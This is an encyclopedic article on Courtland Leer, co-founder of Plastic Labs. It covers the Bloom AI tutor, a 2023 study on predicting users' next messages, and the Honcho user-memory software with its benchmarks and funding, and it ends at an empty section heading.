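# Courtland Leer, co-founder of Plastic Labs: career and public work

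## From teaching to an AI tutor: Leer's background and the founding of Plastic Labs

Courtland Leer is an entrepreneur with a background in education and a co-founder of Plastic Labs, a New York company that makes software for AI applications. Leer's public work centres on how an AI system can come to understand the particular person using it. Leer, Vince Trost and Vineeth Voruganti began with Bloom, an AI tutor for reading and writing. They later gave up the tutor for Honcho, software that gives AI applications a memory and a model of each user. Leer is also the first-named author of a 2023 study of how well AI systems infer what a user is thinking.

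Little about Leer's earlier life is public. Middle Tech (2025), a podcast and newsletter, interviewed Leer in March 2025. It described Leer as based in Lexington, Kentucky, and traced Leer's ideas about AI to a background in education and philosophy. In June 2023 Plastic Labs wrote that two of its co-founders had taught extensively, both as private tutors and in the classroom. The company did not name them, but Leer is very probably one, since Middle Tech described Leer's path as "from classrooms to cognition". Neither the company nor the podcast named a school, university, employer or year, so it is unclear where Leer studied, whom Leer taught and for how long.

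Nearly all the evidence about Leer's work comes from interested parties: the company, one of its investors, and podcasts that invited the founders to talk about their product. These are good sources for what the founders built and what they hoped it would do, but not for how well it worked, because they seldom give measurements. Plastic Labs publishes the full text of its blog without bylines, so an opinion there can be attributed only to the company unless the post names Leer or reproduces something he published elsewhere.

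### Language models, theory of mind and alignment

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text how to write replies to text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the technology to the general public. The models keep nothing from one conversation to the next, which has mattered for everything Leer's company has done since. When an application seems to remember a user, its developers have inserted earlier messages, or notes about the user, into the text the model receives. Plastic Labs compared language models to writers of horoscopes, who are good at making general statements feel personal.

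Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends. For example, a child watches a friend put a toy in a box and leave the room, then sees someone else move the toy. A child with theory of mind will expect the friend to come back and look in the box. Teachers use the same ability when they work out from a wrong answer what a pupil has misunderstood. Researchers disagree about whether language models have it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how these models monitor their own reasoning, lists several studies that suggest they do, but describes the overall findings as mixed.

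The company took the optimistic side early, arguing that the text models learn from is full of people reasoning about other people. Leer made this point on X in February 2024, calling language models "remarkable empaths" and saying that anyone who had read that much fiction would be one too.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the intended goals and values. Developers usually pursue it by setting one standard of behaviour for all users, but in the interview with Middle Tech, Leer treated it as a problem of user experience. He argued that present systems serve the masses and that applications should adapt to the individual, which Plastic Labs calls individual alignment. In tutoring, for example, two pupils can ask the same question about the same poem and need different replies.

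### The founding of Plastic Labs

AlleyWatch (2025), a news site that covers New York start-ups, dates the company to 2023 and lists Voruganti, Trost and Leer as its founders. The group's work seems to have begun somewhat earlier. By its own account, Plastic Labs started as a research group on education and emerging technology. Its first project explored whether distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies, could improve learning through the incentives and data they make available. The arrival of ChatGPT led the group to turn to language models, which would put the first project before the end of 2022.

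The founders thought early enthusiasts for AI in schools had misjudged the technology. Plastic Labs disputed commentators' claims that AI had solved tutoring, arguing that an off-the-shelf language model was still a one-to-many instructor because it gave every pupil essentially the same experience. The company also thought most new education products made the models worse. Many needlessly limited the models' abilities, which it blamed on misaligned interests in the education market, such as those between the people who pay for a product and the people who use it. The products also forced the models into predictable, scripted behaviour, which the company attributed to a deep misunderstanding of what language models are.

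Accounts differ slightly on who made the resulting tutor. The description of the Ed3 podcast episode *The Power of a Personalized AI Tutor with Bloom* credits Leer, Trost and Thomas Howell, but not Voruganti. AlleyWatch does not list Howell as a founder. The company's 2023 research paper thanks Howell, "of Forum Education", for reviewing the concepts and contributing ideas, which suggests that he was a collaborator from the education side who did not become a recognised founder.

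Variant, an investment firm, bought into Plastic Labs in 2025. *Investing in Plastic Labs*, by Variant's Barabander and Gorman, is the clearest source on who does what at the company. It lists Trost as chief executive, Leer as chief operating officer and Voruganti as chief technology officer. A chief operating officer normally runs a company's daily business, but it does not describe Leer's duties. It is also the latest available source for Leer's title, which may have changed since.

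### Bloom and the two-sigma claim

The tutor takes its name from Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist. In *Tutor-GPT*, the public repository of the tutor's code, Plastic Labs describes the name as a nod to his "Two Sigma Problem". Sigma stands for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In a 1984 article, *The 2 Sigma Problem*, Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils who learned with a tutor, alone or in a group of two or three, finished about two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class of thirty. The average tutored pupil did better than about 98 percent of the ordinary class. The problem was that no society could pay for a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find methods of group teaching that worked as well.

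Later research has found a smaller effect. Benjamin Bloom relied on experiments by two doctoral students that lasted only a few weeks. The tutored pupils also took regular tests and did corrective work until they reached a high mark, so tutoring was not the only difference between them and the ordinary class. Kurt VanLehn, reviewing the research in 2011, put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials in 2020 and found an average of 0.37, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 64th percentile.

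Plastic Labs conceded in June 2023 that people in technology and academia perhaps cite the two-sigma finding too often, but it still treated tutoring's superiority as known. The smaller estimates weaken its argument less than one might expect, because the argument was based on price. The company reckoned that a language model could already provide good one-to-one teaching at about a hundredth of the marginal cost of a human tutor. At that price, a gain of a third of a standard deviation would be a bargain for a school. But the estimates come from human tutors, and a language model may not produce the same gain. The company's 2023 posts about the tutor included no test results from its pupils.

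The founders' ambitions for schooling varied with the audience. On the Ed3 podcast, they described a return to what they called the Aristotelian model, with one tutor per pupil, which they said had prevailed for thousands of years before industrial-age schooling. They presented AI tutoring as a supplement to existing schools. They discussed the difficulty of ensuring equal access and expected falling costs to bring tutoring to more families. On its blog, Plastic Labs went further and suggested that industrial education might prove "a blip in the history of learning".

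### How the tutor arrived at a reply

Bloom began on Discord, a chat service that grew out of video gaming. The founders told the Ed3 podcast that they wanted learning to be more sociable and enjoyable, and that a tutor should be able to relate to a pupil's interests outside class. Pupils pasted in a passage, and the tutor helped them understand or revise it, mostly by asking questions.

When Plastic Labs released the code on 2 June 2023, it explained that each reply took two steps:

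1. The program asked a language model for a "thought" about the pupil's latest message. The thought might concern the pupil's state of mind, learning goals, knowledge of the text or quality of reasoning.
2. The program passed that thought to the model again and asked for the reply that the pupil would read.

Each step had its own running summary. The summary of the thoughts was a ranked list of the pupil's academic needs, which the model made more specific and reordered after every message. The summary of the dialogue was meant to record progress and keep the conversation from repeating itself. The code in Plastic Labs' repository also let whoever ran the Discord version send the thoughts to a separate channel, where people could read what the model had inferred before it answered.

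None of this required further training of the model. The two co-founders with teaching experience wrote sample dialogues showing how to respond in a range of situations, and the program gave these to the model as examples. If Leer was one of the two, these dialogues are the most direct contribution of Leer's teaching to the product. *Tutor-GPT and Pedagogical Reasoning*, a version of the announcement posted on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, explains the thinking behind the design most plainly. It says that teachers constantly build and revise psychological models of their students, and that good teachers do so without noticing.

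Plastic Labs illustrated the result with a pupil who asks outright for the answer. By the company's account, Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, chided the pupil and restated the question, while Bloom explained why the task was worth doing and then offered help from a different angle. Plastic Labs chose and judged the example itself, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tutor was better. But it does show that the founders wanted a tutor to base its reply on a guess about why the pupil had asked.

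Ten days later the company changed the first step because it had run into a problem familiar to teachers. Pupils often cannot say what they need, and explaining an assignment in full before starting is tiresome. Plastic Labs considered adding buttons for different kinds of task but rejected them as too rigid. Instead, each time the pupil wrote something, the program asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to predict the pupil's unobserved mental state and list the information that would improve the prediction. The program inserted the answer into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's message, so the model was in effect rewriting part of its own instructions.

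The change turned Bloom from a literacy tutor into a general study companion. Plastic Labs also removed almost every mention of "tutor" and "student" from the instructions, because it had found that those words pushed the model towards a stereotype of teaching. It reported that Bloom became more pleasant to talk to, more likely to follow a tangent and, "in many ways", a mirror of the person using it. The company considered the mirroring a benefit and compared it to the effect of a favourite teacher. In its announcement, it did not discuss the risk that a tutor that takes on its pupil's manner might also go along with the pupil's mistakes.

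### Why the founders gave up the tutor

Plastic Labs ran Bloom for free for nine months, and thousands of people used it. In January 2024, the company called the tutor "remarkably effective" but said it had not known enough about each pupil. The investors Barabander and Gorman wrote that pupils "weren't learning effectively" because the application did not understand who they were or how they learned. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither the company nor its investors published figures that would show which is right. Plastic Labs had reason to praise its first product, and the investors had reason to stress its failure because they were introducing its successor.

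They agreed on the cause, however, which follows from the way language models work. Bloom's guesses about a pupil rested on a limited stretch of recent conversation. A human tutor who has taught the same child for a term knows much more, and Plastic Labs gave a long list of examples, including the child's history, beliefs, tastes, hopes and fears. The company thought the underlying models had plenty of subject knowledge, but that the tutor lacked a way to gather knowledge of a person over many sessions and use it at the right moment.

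Plastic Labs had begun to move away from education while its tutor, Bloom, was still growing. In the 2 June 2023 post that released Bloom's code, it wrote that existing models lacked the necessary intimacy with their users, that many other AI tools were facing the same problem, and that it would next build infrastructure for exchanging personal data securely between AI systems. The usual account, in which the founders built a tutor, ran into this problem and then changed course, therefore slightly simplifies the order of events.

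Later that year the company joined an AI programme for start-ups run by Betaworks, a New York investor, and used it to research whether a model could learn about a pupil by predicting the pupil's next message and examining its own errors. The founders published the results in October 2023 and added the method to Bloom. By then they had concluded that every developer of an AI application would face the same gap, and that one shared solution made more sense than hundreds of private ones. Plastic Labs announced Honcho in January 2024, kept Bloom running for a time as a demonstration, and then suspended it.

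## The 2023 study of theory of mind in language models

In October 2023, the founders of Plastic Labs published their research on Bloom in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (Leer, Trost and Voruganti, 2023). They tested whether a language model predicts a user's next message better when it can use notes about its earlier mistakes, and found a modest improvement. The paper does not specify what each of the three contributed, so its ideas cannot be credited to Leer alone.

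The founders started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a person who delegates a task (the principal) depends on someone (the agent) who has different interests and usually knows more about the job. The founders expected AI systems to act for people on a large scale, and thought a system would have to understand its user closely to act as the user would. They thought emails and documents gave only a superficial picture of a person. They wanted the beliefs, emotions and intentions that people pick up from one another in conversation, and wanted to gather them without asking the user any questions.

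### Learning from wrong predictions

In developmental psychology, violation of expectation is mainly a way to study infants, who cannot answer questions. Researchers show infants an event that should surprise them, such as a solid object that seems to pass through a wall, and a similar event that should not. If the infants look longer at the first event, the researchers infer that the infants expected something else. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used the method in 2005 to argue that 15-month-olds keep track of other people's false beliefs.

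Leer and colleagues used the term more broadly, for learning from the difference between a prediction and what actually happens. Looking times alone do not show that surprise leads to learning, so the founders relied on a 2022 study by Garvin Brod and colleagues, which found that people learn surprising information better if they have first made an explicit prediction. They also drew on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and learns from its errors.

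To get a language model to do something similar, they used metacognitive prompting, which means instructing a model to examine and revise its own inferences before it answers. They reported that a model that reasons and answers in one pass often disregards its own reasoning, especially when the task involves someone's state of mind. They therefore split the work into separate requests to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes down what the user may be thinking, what the user is likely to write next and what further information would improve the prediction.
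2. The program uses that list of missing information to search a store of facts about the user, saved from earlier exchanges. It looks for entries that are close in meaning, so the wording need not match.
3. GPT-4 revises its prediction in the light of those facts.
4. When the user's message arrives, GPT-4 describes how it differed from the revised prediction and why.
5. GPT-4 turns that difference into one or more facts about the user. The program checks them for repetition and saves them.

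In an invented example, a pupil asks Bloom whether the opening of an essay on *Macbeth* is good enough. GPT-4 predicts that the pupil will ask for a better version, and lists the pupil's usual response to criticism as useful information. The program finds a fact from an earlier conversation, that this pupil likes to make corrections alone, and GPT-4 now predicts that the pupil will ask which sentence needs work. Bloom asks what the paragraph is meant to prove, and the pupil replies that it's impossible to give an opinion because the teacher has banned the word "I". The prediction was wrong, and the program saves a new fact, that the pupil gets stuck on rules given without reasons. Bloom can use this the next time a teacher sets such a rule.

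GPT-4 itself never changes in this process. Everything it "learns" is kept in the growing store of notes, an idea Plastic Labs later used in Honcho. The founders recognised that the notes would be sensitive because they contain things the user never chose to disclose, and they named manipulation and discrimination among the dangers. They proposed encrypting the notes and perhaps giving users the only keys. They also admitted to assuming that users did not know a model was predicting them; people who did know might become harder to predict.

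### The experiment and its results

Leer and colleagues ran two versions of Bloom on its website. One used the full method, while the other predicted the user's next message from the current conversation alone. They kept only conversations of at least three turns, which left 59 with the full method and 55 without it. GPT-4 then gave each prediction one of five ratings, based on the tutor's last message and what the user actually wrote.

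| GPT-4's rating of the prediction | Full method (329 messages) | Conversation only (637 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

For the statistical test, the founders counted the top two ratings as good and the bottom two as bad, and left out the neutral ones. With the full method, 113 of 312 predictions were good (36 percent), compared with 173 of 615 (28 percent) without it. A chi-square test gave a statistic of 5.97. If the two versions were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15 times in a thousand.

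The text of the paper mistakenly gives the rise in "somewhat" ratings as 51 percent. The founders' own figures show that the share nearly doubled, from 12.1 to 23.7 percent. The 51 percent may have come from dividing the smaller figure by the larger. The founders also called the fall in "very" ratings slight, although it was almost a third. Even with the full method, GPT-4 rated three in five predictions as poor or wrong.

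The full method therefore produced fewer badly wrong predictions and fewer exactly right ones. The founders described this as a smoothing effect and took it as a sign of better predictions. Vaguer predictions would produce the same pattern, even if GPT-4 understood the user no better. If the revised predictions covered more possibilities, GPT-4 would rate more of them somewhat right and fewer of them exactly right or plainly wrong.

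A larger difficulty is that the two versions predicted different messages. The stored facts also influenced what Bloom wrote, and a pupil's answer depends on the tutor's reply. The full method was slower too, which the founders thought had probably cut conversations short. Its conversations averaged fewer than six messages, against nearly twelve in the other group, and early messages may be easier or harder to predict than late ones. A cleaner experiment would use one set of messages and predict each twice, with and without the stored facts. It would also give both versions a chance to revise, since only the full method had one here and revising might help even without the facts.

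The test result is also less secure than it looks, because a chi-square test requires independent observations and these messages came from only 114 conversations. Messages from one person in one sitting tend to be alike. The statistic was about one and a half times the usual threshold for significance, so moderate similarity within conversations could make the result non-significant.

GPT-4 graded its own predictions, and no person checked the grades. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser warn in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that models used as judges tend to favour their own output and longer answers. The bias towards their own output matters less here because GPT-4 wrote the predictions in both groups, but the bias towards length could matter if revision made the predictions longer. Leer and colleagues called their scoring method "naive" and suggested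 using human graders to build a better one.

The experiment also did not measure whether pupils learned more. The founders expected predictions to improve as the store of facts grew, but they did not report accuracy over time.

### Does better prediction amount to theory of mind?

The paper appeared during an argument over whether language models have any theory of mind. Earlier in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that OpenAI's models could pass tests designed for children. In one test, a character named Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99 percent probability that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate.

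Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still assigned "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent. When Sam could not read, the figure was 98 percent. In another story, a man moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 percent probability to his thinking that the cat was in the basket. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a machine that can answer 5 × 5 but not 213 × 261 has probably memorised some sums without learning to multiply. In a reply quoted by Sarıtaş and colleagues, Kosinski said that Ullman had altered only two of 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model succeeds.

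Ullman's examples of failure came from GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but his worry about robustness still applies. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six later models and a group of people 600 tasks in which they had to make another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent and was the only model to beat the humans, but it coped less well than they did when the context changed.

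Researchers also agree less now about what a good test would be. According to *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, existing tests are too narrow, have leaked into training data, have become too easy or involve no interaction. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, point out that most experiments test only whether the model can predict what others will do, whereas people also use theory of mind to plan how to change someone's beliefs. The Bloom experiment also tested only prediction, since GPT-4 graded the predictions and not what the tutor did with them.

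Leer and colleagues cited Ullman's paper. They expected the argument over whether models "have" theory of mind to continue, but said the ability was undeniably useful either way. This is a reasonable defence of their narrower claim that stored facts reduce prediction error. To show this, they needed a fair comparison and a reliable way to grade predictions, whether or not GPT-4 understood anyone. A note that a pupil usually asks for an example would improve the next prediction even if the model had only learned a pattern.

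The same point weakens the case for mentioning theory of mind in the title. The experiment compared predictions with the pupils' messages, and nobody asked the pupils what they had been thinking. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) argues that a model which can accurately anticipate the next turn in a conversation must be reasoning, at least implicitly, about the speaker's intentions and beliefs. But that argument depends on accuracy, and most of Bloom's predictions were wrong.

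Later reviews have mentioned the study briefly. Sarıtaş and colleagues included Bloom in a table of theory of mind tests. They focused their discussion of metacognitive prompting on Wang and Zhao's five-step method of the same name, and called the Plastic Labs version "less well-known" in a footnote. *Metacognition in LLMs*, the 2026 survey, cites the paper as showing that metacognitive prompting can improve theory of mind in language models, which is more than the founders measured. It also criticizes researchers for often using "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Much of the Bloom method fits that description, although the step in which GPT-4 examines its own wrong prediction is closer to the psychological meaning.

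### The next-message test of 2025

Plastic Labs returned to the problem on 28 February 2025 with *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next*, which used a test that did not need a judge. The company took 123 snippets of conversation from its team's private Discord channels, each with six to ten messages between two people. A model had to pick the real next message out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week, wrote the three decoys, and the staff could not reliably tell them from the real message.

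The published sample is a conversation between "Vince" and "Courtland", evidently Trost and Leer, about how to tell whether Honcho has represented a person faithfully. Leer proposes watching how the person's Honcho bets in a prediction market or interacts with other agents in a simulated social setting. The model has to choose what Trost wrote next.

The company tested each model with the snippet alone, with the preceding 50 or 100 messages, and with a short personality profile that a smaller model had written from those messages. Extra context helped almost every model, and for most of them the profile worked at least as well as the full messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring nearly 60 percent with the profile, and GPT-4.5 was the only other model to score clearly above 40 percent. Both models have long since been superseded. The finding about profiles mattered to the company because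 Honcho works on the same principle.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top-scoring model, had also written the wrong answers. It may have recognised its own style and ruled them out, which would require no knowledge of the team. Plastic Labs acknowledged this possibility but argued that the model's success was more notable because it had to see through its own convincing fakes. That does not answer the objection, because a model may be unusually good at spotting answers it wrote itself. Decoys from another model would have helped to settle the question, and the company listed this as future work. The sample was also small. With 123 questions, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

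The company wrote that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored "well below random", and it included the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them. It also wrote that this version scored 10 to 15 points lower than the ordinary one. Measured against the top score of nearly 60 percent, that would put it at about 45 to 50 percent, far above chance. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to rely on the smaller claim that reasoning made Claude worse at this test.

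In August 2025, Plastic Labs nevertheless repeated that its research suggested that training models to reason hampers their social intelligence. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* points to a different explanation. In its experiments, thinking before predicting a person's next turn helped mainly when the training rewarded a model for matching real human conversation. The weakness Plastic Labs saw in early 2025 may therefore have come from training the models' reasoning largely on mathematics and code, rather than from reasoning itself.

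## Honcho: the product, the funding and Leer's present work

According to Plastic Labs, the name Honcho comes from "Local Honcho", a term Leer came across in Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *Rainbows End*. The term refers to a trusted operator whom intelligence agencies place close to each mission to sort information and direct the agents, because people in the novel live among so much data and keep up so many identities. The word "honcho" comes from the Japanese *hanchō*, meaning a squad leader.

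Vinge's operator resembled the solution the founders were moving toward after their work on Bloom. They wanted one trusted source to hold a user's context and give each AI application what it needed, so that someone using a dozen applications would not have to explain the same things to each. In the novel a human has to do this job because AI research has more or less failed, but the founders thought a language model could do it. Plastic Labs credits Leer with finding the term and the whole team with the idea.

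### How Honcho works

Honcho is mainly a tool for developers. A developer connects an application to it, and the application passes on the messages that people write. The current design, as Plastic Labs (2026) describes it, has three stages:

1. A small language model reads each new message and writes down the facts in it. The program adds these to the representation, the set of conclusions that Honcho stores about whoever wrote the message.
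2. From time to time, an AI agent goes back over the stored facts and old conversations. It draws further conclusions, merges duplicates, removes clutter and forms hypotheses to check against later messages. The company calls this "dreaming", and Plastic Labs' documentation labels it experimental.
3. The application fetches what it needs. It can get a ready-made selection of conclusions and recent messages in about a fifth of a second. It can also ask a question in ordinary language, such as how this user takes criticism, and a stronger model then searches the representation as often as necessary and writes an answer.

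The company sorts conclusions into four kinds by how certain they are. It illustrates them with Alice, an invented office worker who has two short chats with colleagues. On Monday she talks about her daughter's soccer match and her usual Sunday run before church. She took up running three years ago, after her doctor mentioned her cholesterol, and is now training for a half-marathon. On Thursday she turns down a burger because she has brought a salad, and mentions finishing a book during her run the previous morning.

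| Kind of conclusion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The person said it | Alice is training for a half-marathon in October |
| Deductive | It must be true if the explicit facts are | Alice is a parent |
| Inductive | A pattern that probably holds | Alice often runs in the mornings |
| Abductive | A plausible explanation of what the person does | Alice values her health proactively |

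Each conclusion must come with its evidence, which can include other conclusions only if they are of a more certain kind. A guess about Alice's character can rest on the pattern of her morning runs, but not the other way around. In principle, a developer can trace any conclusion back to the messages behind it.

Suppose an assistant wants to book a call with Alice for seven o'clock next Tuesday. She has never mentioned early calls or Tuesdays, so a search of her old messages may find nothing useful. At best it returns one or both of the messages about running, and the model has to work out the pattern while replying. Honcho has already stored the pattern with both messages as evidence, so the assistant can suggest nine o'clock or ask her, which would be wiser because two runs are little evidence. Barabander and Gorman likewise write that searching stored messages captures a user's interactions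 but not the user.

The abductive conclusions are the most ambitious part of the design and the easiest to doubt. In the company's example, Honcho also concludes from the same two chats that Alice is highly organised and probably has a "growth mindset". These statements would fit many people, which was the company's own point when it compared language models to horoscope writers. "Proactively" is also an odd word to use about Alice, who started running after a doctor's warning. Honcho labels these conclusions as hypotheses, but this protects the user only if the application treats them that way.

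### From users to peers

Plastic Labs released Honcho in January 2024. In the spring of 2025, it offered early access to a hosted version, which it runs for customers. The early design assumed one person talking to one assistant. Each application had users, each user had sessions, and each session had messages. A developer who wanted two AI agents to talk to each other had to set up each as a user of the other and store every conversation twice, and had no clean way to add a third agent.

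On 18 August 2025 Plastic Labs announced a redesign of Honcho that removed the distinction between users and assistants. Every participant became a "peer", whether a person, an AI agent or a game character, and a session could include any number of peers. The company said that AI agents had spread on Twitter after it released YouSim, an identity simulator, and that this had convinced it that Honcho should not be limited to human psychology.

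The redesign also let developers restrict what one peer knows about another. The company's example comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in public and in private. Alice tells the whole table that she will be peaceful, then privately asks Bob to help her attack Charlie. If Charlie asks Honcho whether to trust Alice, it should say yes, even though that answer is false, because it is supposed to represent Charlie's point of view and he has seen only the public promise. The case resembles the theory of mind test with the moved toy, but Honcho gets it right by keeping separate records, so no model has to infer what Charlie missed.

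### Neuromancer and Honcho 3

On the same day, the company introduced Neuromancer XR, its first language model trained specifically for Honcho. The name comes from William Gibson's 1984 novel, in which an AI can copy a human personality into a computer network. Plastic Labs took Qwen3-8B, a small, openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on about 10,000 hand-checked examples of drawing conclusions from a conversation. Neuromancer XR handled only explicit and deductive conclusions, and the company planned a second model for the other two kinds.

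To test Neuromancer XR, the company had three models draw conclusions from the conversations in LoCoMo, a set of questions about long chats between two speakers. Claude 4 Sonnet then answered the questions using each model's conclusions. It got 86.9 percent right with Neuromancer XR's conclusions, 80.0 percent with its own and 69.6 percent with those of the untrained Qwen model. Only the model drawing the conclusions varied, so this is fair evidence that the training worked. The untrained model had tended to pack several facts into one entry and to present speculation as deduction, and 10,000 tidy examples could plausibly correct both problems.

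The scores are less useful for comparison with other companies' products, because Plastic Labs wrote its own marking instructions and more lenient marking gives higher scores. The company told GPT-4o mini, the model that marked the answers, to pass any answer that contained the expected one, even among unrelated details, because Honcho is meant to supply extra context. It also allowed the model to overrule the official answer where the evidence did not support it, because some official answers are wrong.

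In August 2025, Plastic Labs argued that the reasoning should happen early, as messages arrive, because a model that forms its theory of the user only while answering produces theories that are short-lived, hidden and unpredictable. In *Honcho 3*, released on 26 January 2026, the first step now records only explicit facts, which is cheaper and faster. The rest of the reasoning moved into the background "dreams" and the answering stage, where a model now decides what to search for. Plastic Labs called this last change the most important one for its test results. It somewhat weakens the contrast with ordinary search, since a good part of Honcho's performance now comes from a capable model searching well when a question is asked.

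The new version also introduced five levels of effort for answering questions, priced from a tenth of a cent to 50 cents. The company suggested using the higher levels to write full research reports on a user. In 2023 the founders had warned that notes of this kind could be used to manipulate people or discriminate against them.

### What the benchmark scores measure

In December 2025 Plastic Labs published its own tests of Honcho on three benchmarks. It reported scores of 90.4 percent on LongMem S and 89.9 percent on LoCoMo, and claimed that both were the best in the field.

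LongMem S has 500 questions, each with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), roughly the length of a novel. Each answer depends on one or a few messages, and the rest are irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 62.6 percent with the whole history and 89.2 percent with only the sessions that held the answer. With Honcho, it scored 90.4 percent while reading an average of 11 percent of the history. Honcho therefore removed almost all the harm that irrelevant text does to this model, a real achievement if the figures are right.

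LoCoMo's conversations are much shorter, at about 16,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.9 percent on its own. The company's results by type of question add up to 1,378 correct answers out of 1,540, or 89.5 percent, slightly below its headline figure.

Plastic Labs itself wrote that tests like these no longer meant much, because the best models can now read the whole history and find the answer unaided. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 92.0 percent on LongMem S without Honcho and 92.6 percent with it, a difference of three questions. The company concluded that memory products should instead be judged on whether they can handle more text than a model can take in at once or save money. It calculated that Honcho cut the cost of running LongMem S with Gemini 3 Pro from $115 to about $47.

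For the first, it used BEAM, a benchmark from October 2025 with histories of up to ten million tokens and scores from 0 to 1. Honcho scored 0.630 on the shortest version, while the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark was 0.358. Most of that lead came from a better language model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.53 without Honcho. On the longest version, which is too long for the model to read, Honcho scored 0.406, compared with 0.266 in the paper.

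Plastic Labs used models from Google and Anthropic for these tests, not Neuromancer. It also switched dreaming off for LongMem S and for all but the shortest version of BEAM. The tests therefore mostly measure how well a model can search a store of facts, and provide little evidence about the patterns and explanations that are supposed to set Honcho apart. Plastic Labs accepted the general point, saying that its real aim was to answer questions such as what a person wants and what would surprise them, and that benchmarks do not test for that. Its next-message test of early 2025 came closer to testing this, though it had faults.

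### Rivals' replies

The December post also criticised competitors, noting that Hindsight, a memory system from the company Vectorize, had scored 91.4 percent on LongMem S using Gemini 3 Pro, less than Gemini scored by itself. Vectorize's *The Agent Memory Benchmark* (2026), published in April, compared Hindsight directly with Honcho and claimed the strongest published result on the ten-million-token version of BEAM, a benchmark Plastic Labs had chosen. Cognee's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) claims the best BEAM results for Cognee's own product. Mem0, another competitor, presents itself as an alternative to Honcho and publishes higher scores for itself on every test for which it gives a figure.

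The scores in Plastic Labs' *AI memory for agents that reasons*, the product page as it stood in November 2026, have hardly moved since the previous December:

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Honcho, December 2025 | Honcho, November 2026 | Mem0, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMem S | 62.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| LoCoMo | 83.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 0.53 | 0.630 | 0.630 | – |
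| BEAM, 500,000 tokens | – | 0.649 | 0.646 | – |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | – | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | – | 0.406 | 0.409 | 0.486 |

Plastic Labs still describes Honcho as state of the art on all three benchmarks. That is no longer true on the published numbers, although nobody can say with confidence which product is best, because each company tests its own system and the choice of language model can matter more than the memory software. Cognee concedes that scores can change when someone repeats a test, and that it matters more whether memory helps an agent with its actual tasks. Newer benchmarks are starting to measure this. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), a guide updated in September, describes one, STATE-Bench, that checks whether an agent finishes a real task rather than whether it finds the right fact.

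### The money behind the company

Plastic Labs' first known backer was Betaworks, whose AI Camp for start-ups the founders joined in 2023. The company's main fundraising was a pre-seed round two years later, led by Betaworks and two venture capital firms, Variant and White Star Capital. Mozilla Ventures, Seed Club Ventures, Greycroft and Differential Ventures also took part, along with three individual investors. One of them, Thomas Howell, is very probably the Howell who had helped with Bloom.

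The round raised $5.35 million. ChainCatcher's *AI platform Plastic Labs completes $5.35 million Pre-Seed funding* (2025) and AlleyWatch gave that figure. Plastic Labs also gave it in an early version of its announcement, then rounded it up to $5.4 million in the later version. AlleyWatch put the company's total funding at $6 million, which leaves about $650,000 from before the round. Some of that may have come through the Betaworks programme, but AlleyWatch gave no breakdown.

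Sources disagree on when Plastic Labs announced the round. ChainCatcher reported it on 11 April 2025 and AlleyWatch three days later. The announcement on Plastic Labs' blog is dated 10 May, too late to be when the news first came out. Middle Tech, in a newsletter dated 31 March, wrote that the company had announced the round "last week". April is the best-supported date, because two news outlets reported the round that month and ChainCatcher also reported the opening of early access to Honcho, which the company announced in the same post as the funding.

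The company changed both the amount and its description of Honcho between the two versions of that post. In the earlier one, it said Honcho was always running "theory of mind inference" on what users wrote, and advertised for an engineer to train theory of mind models. In the later one, it said Honcho was "always reasoning" and advertised for an engineer to train reasoning models. Honcho was still the same product, but the company had stopped marketing it in the terms used in the founders' 2023 paper.

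Explaining Variant's investment, Barabander and Gorman reported that hundreds of applications were on the waiting list, including sobriety coaches, reading assistants and shopping tools. Variant also hoped for a shared network of user data, which Plastic Labs planned to build once enough applications used Honcho.

### Leer and the company in late 2026

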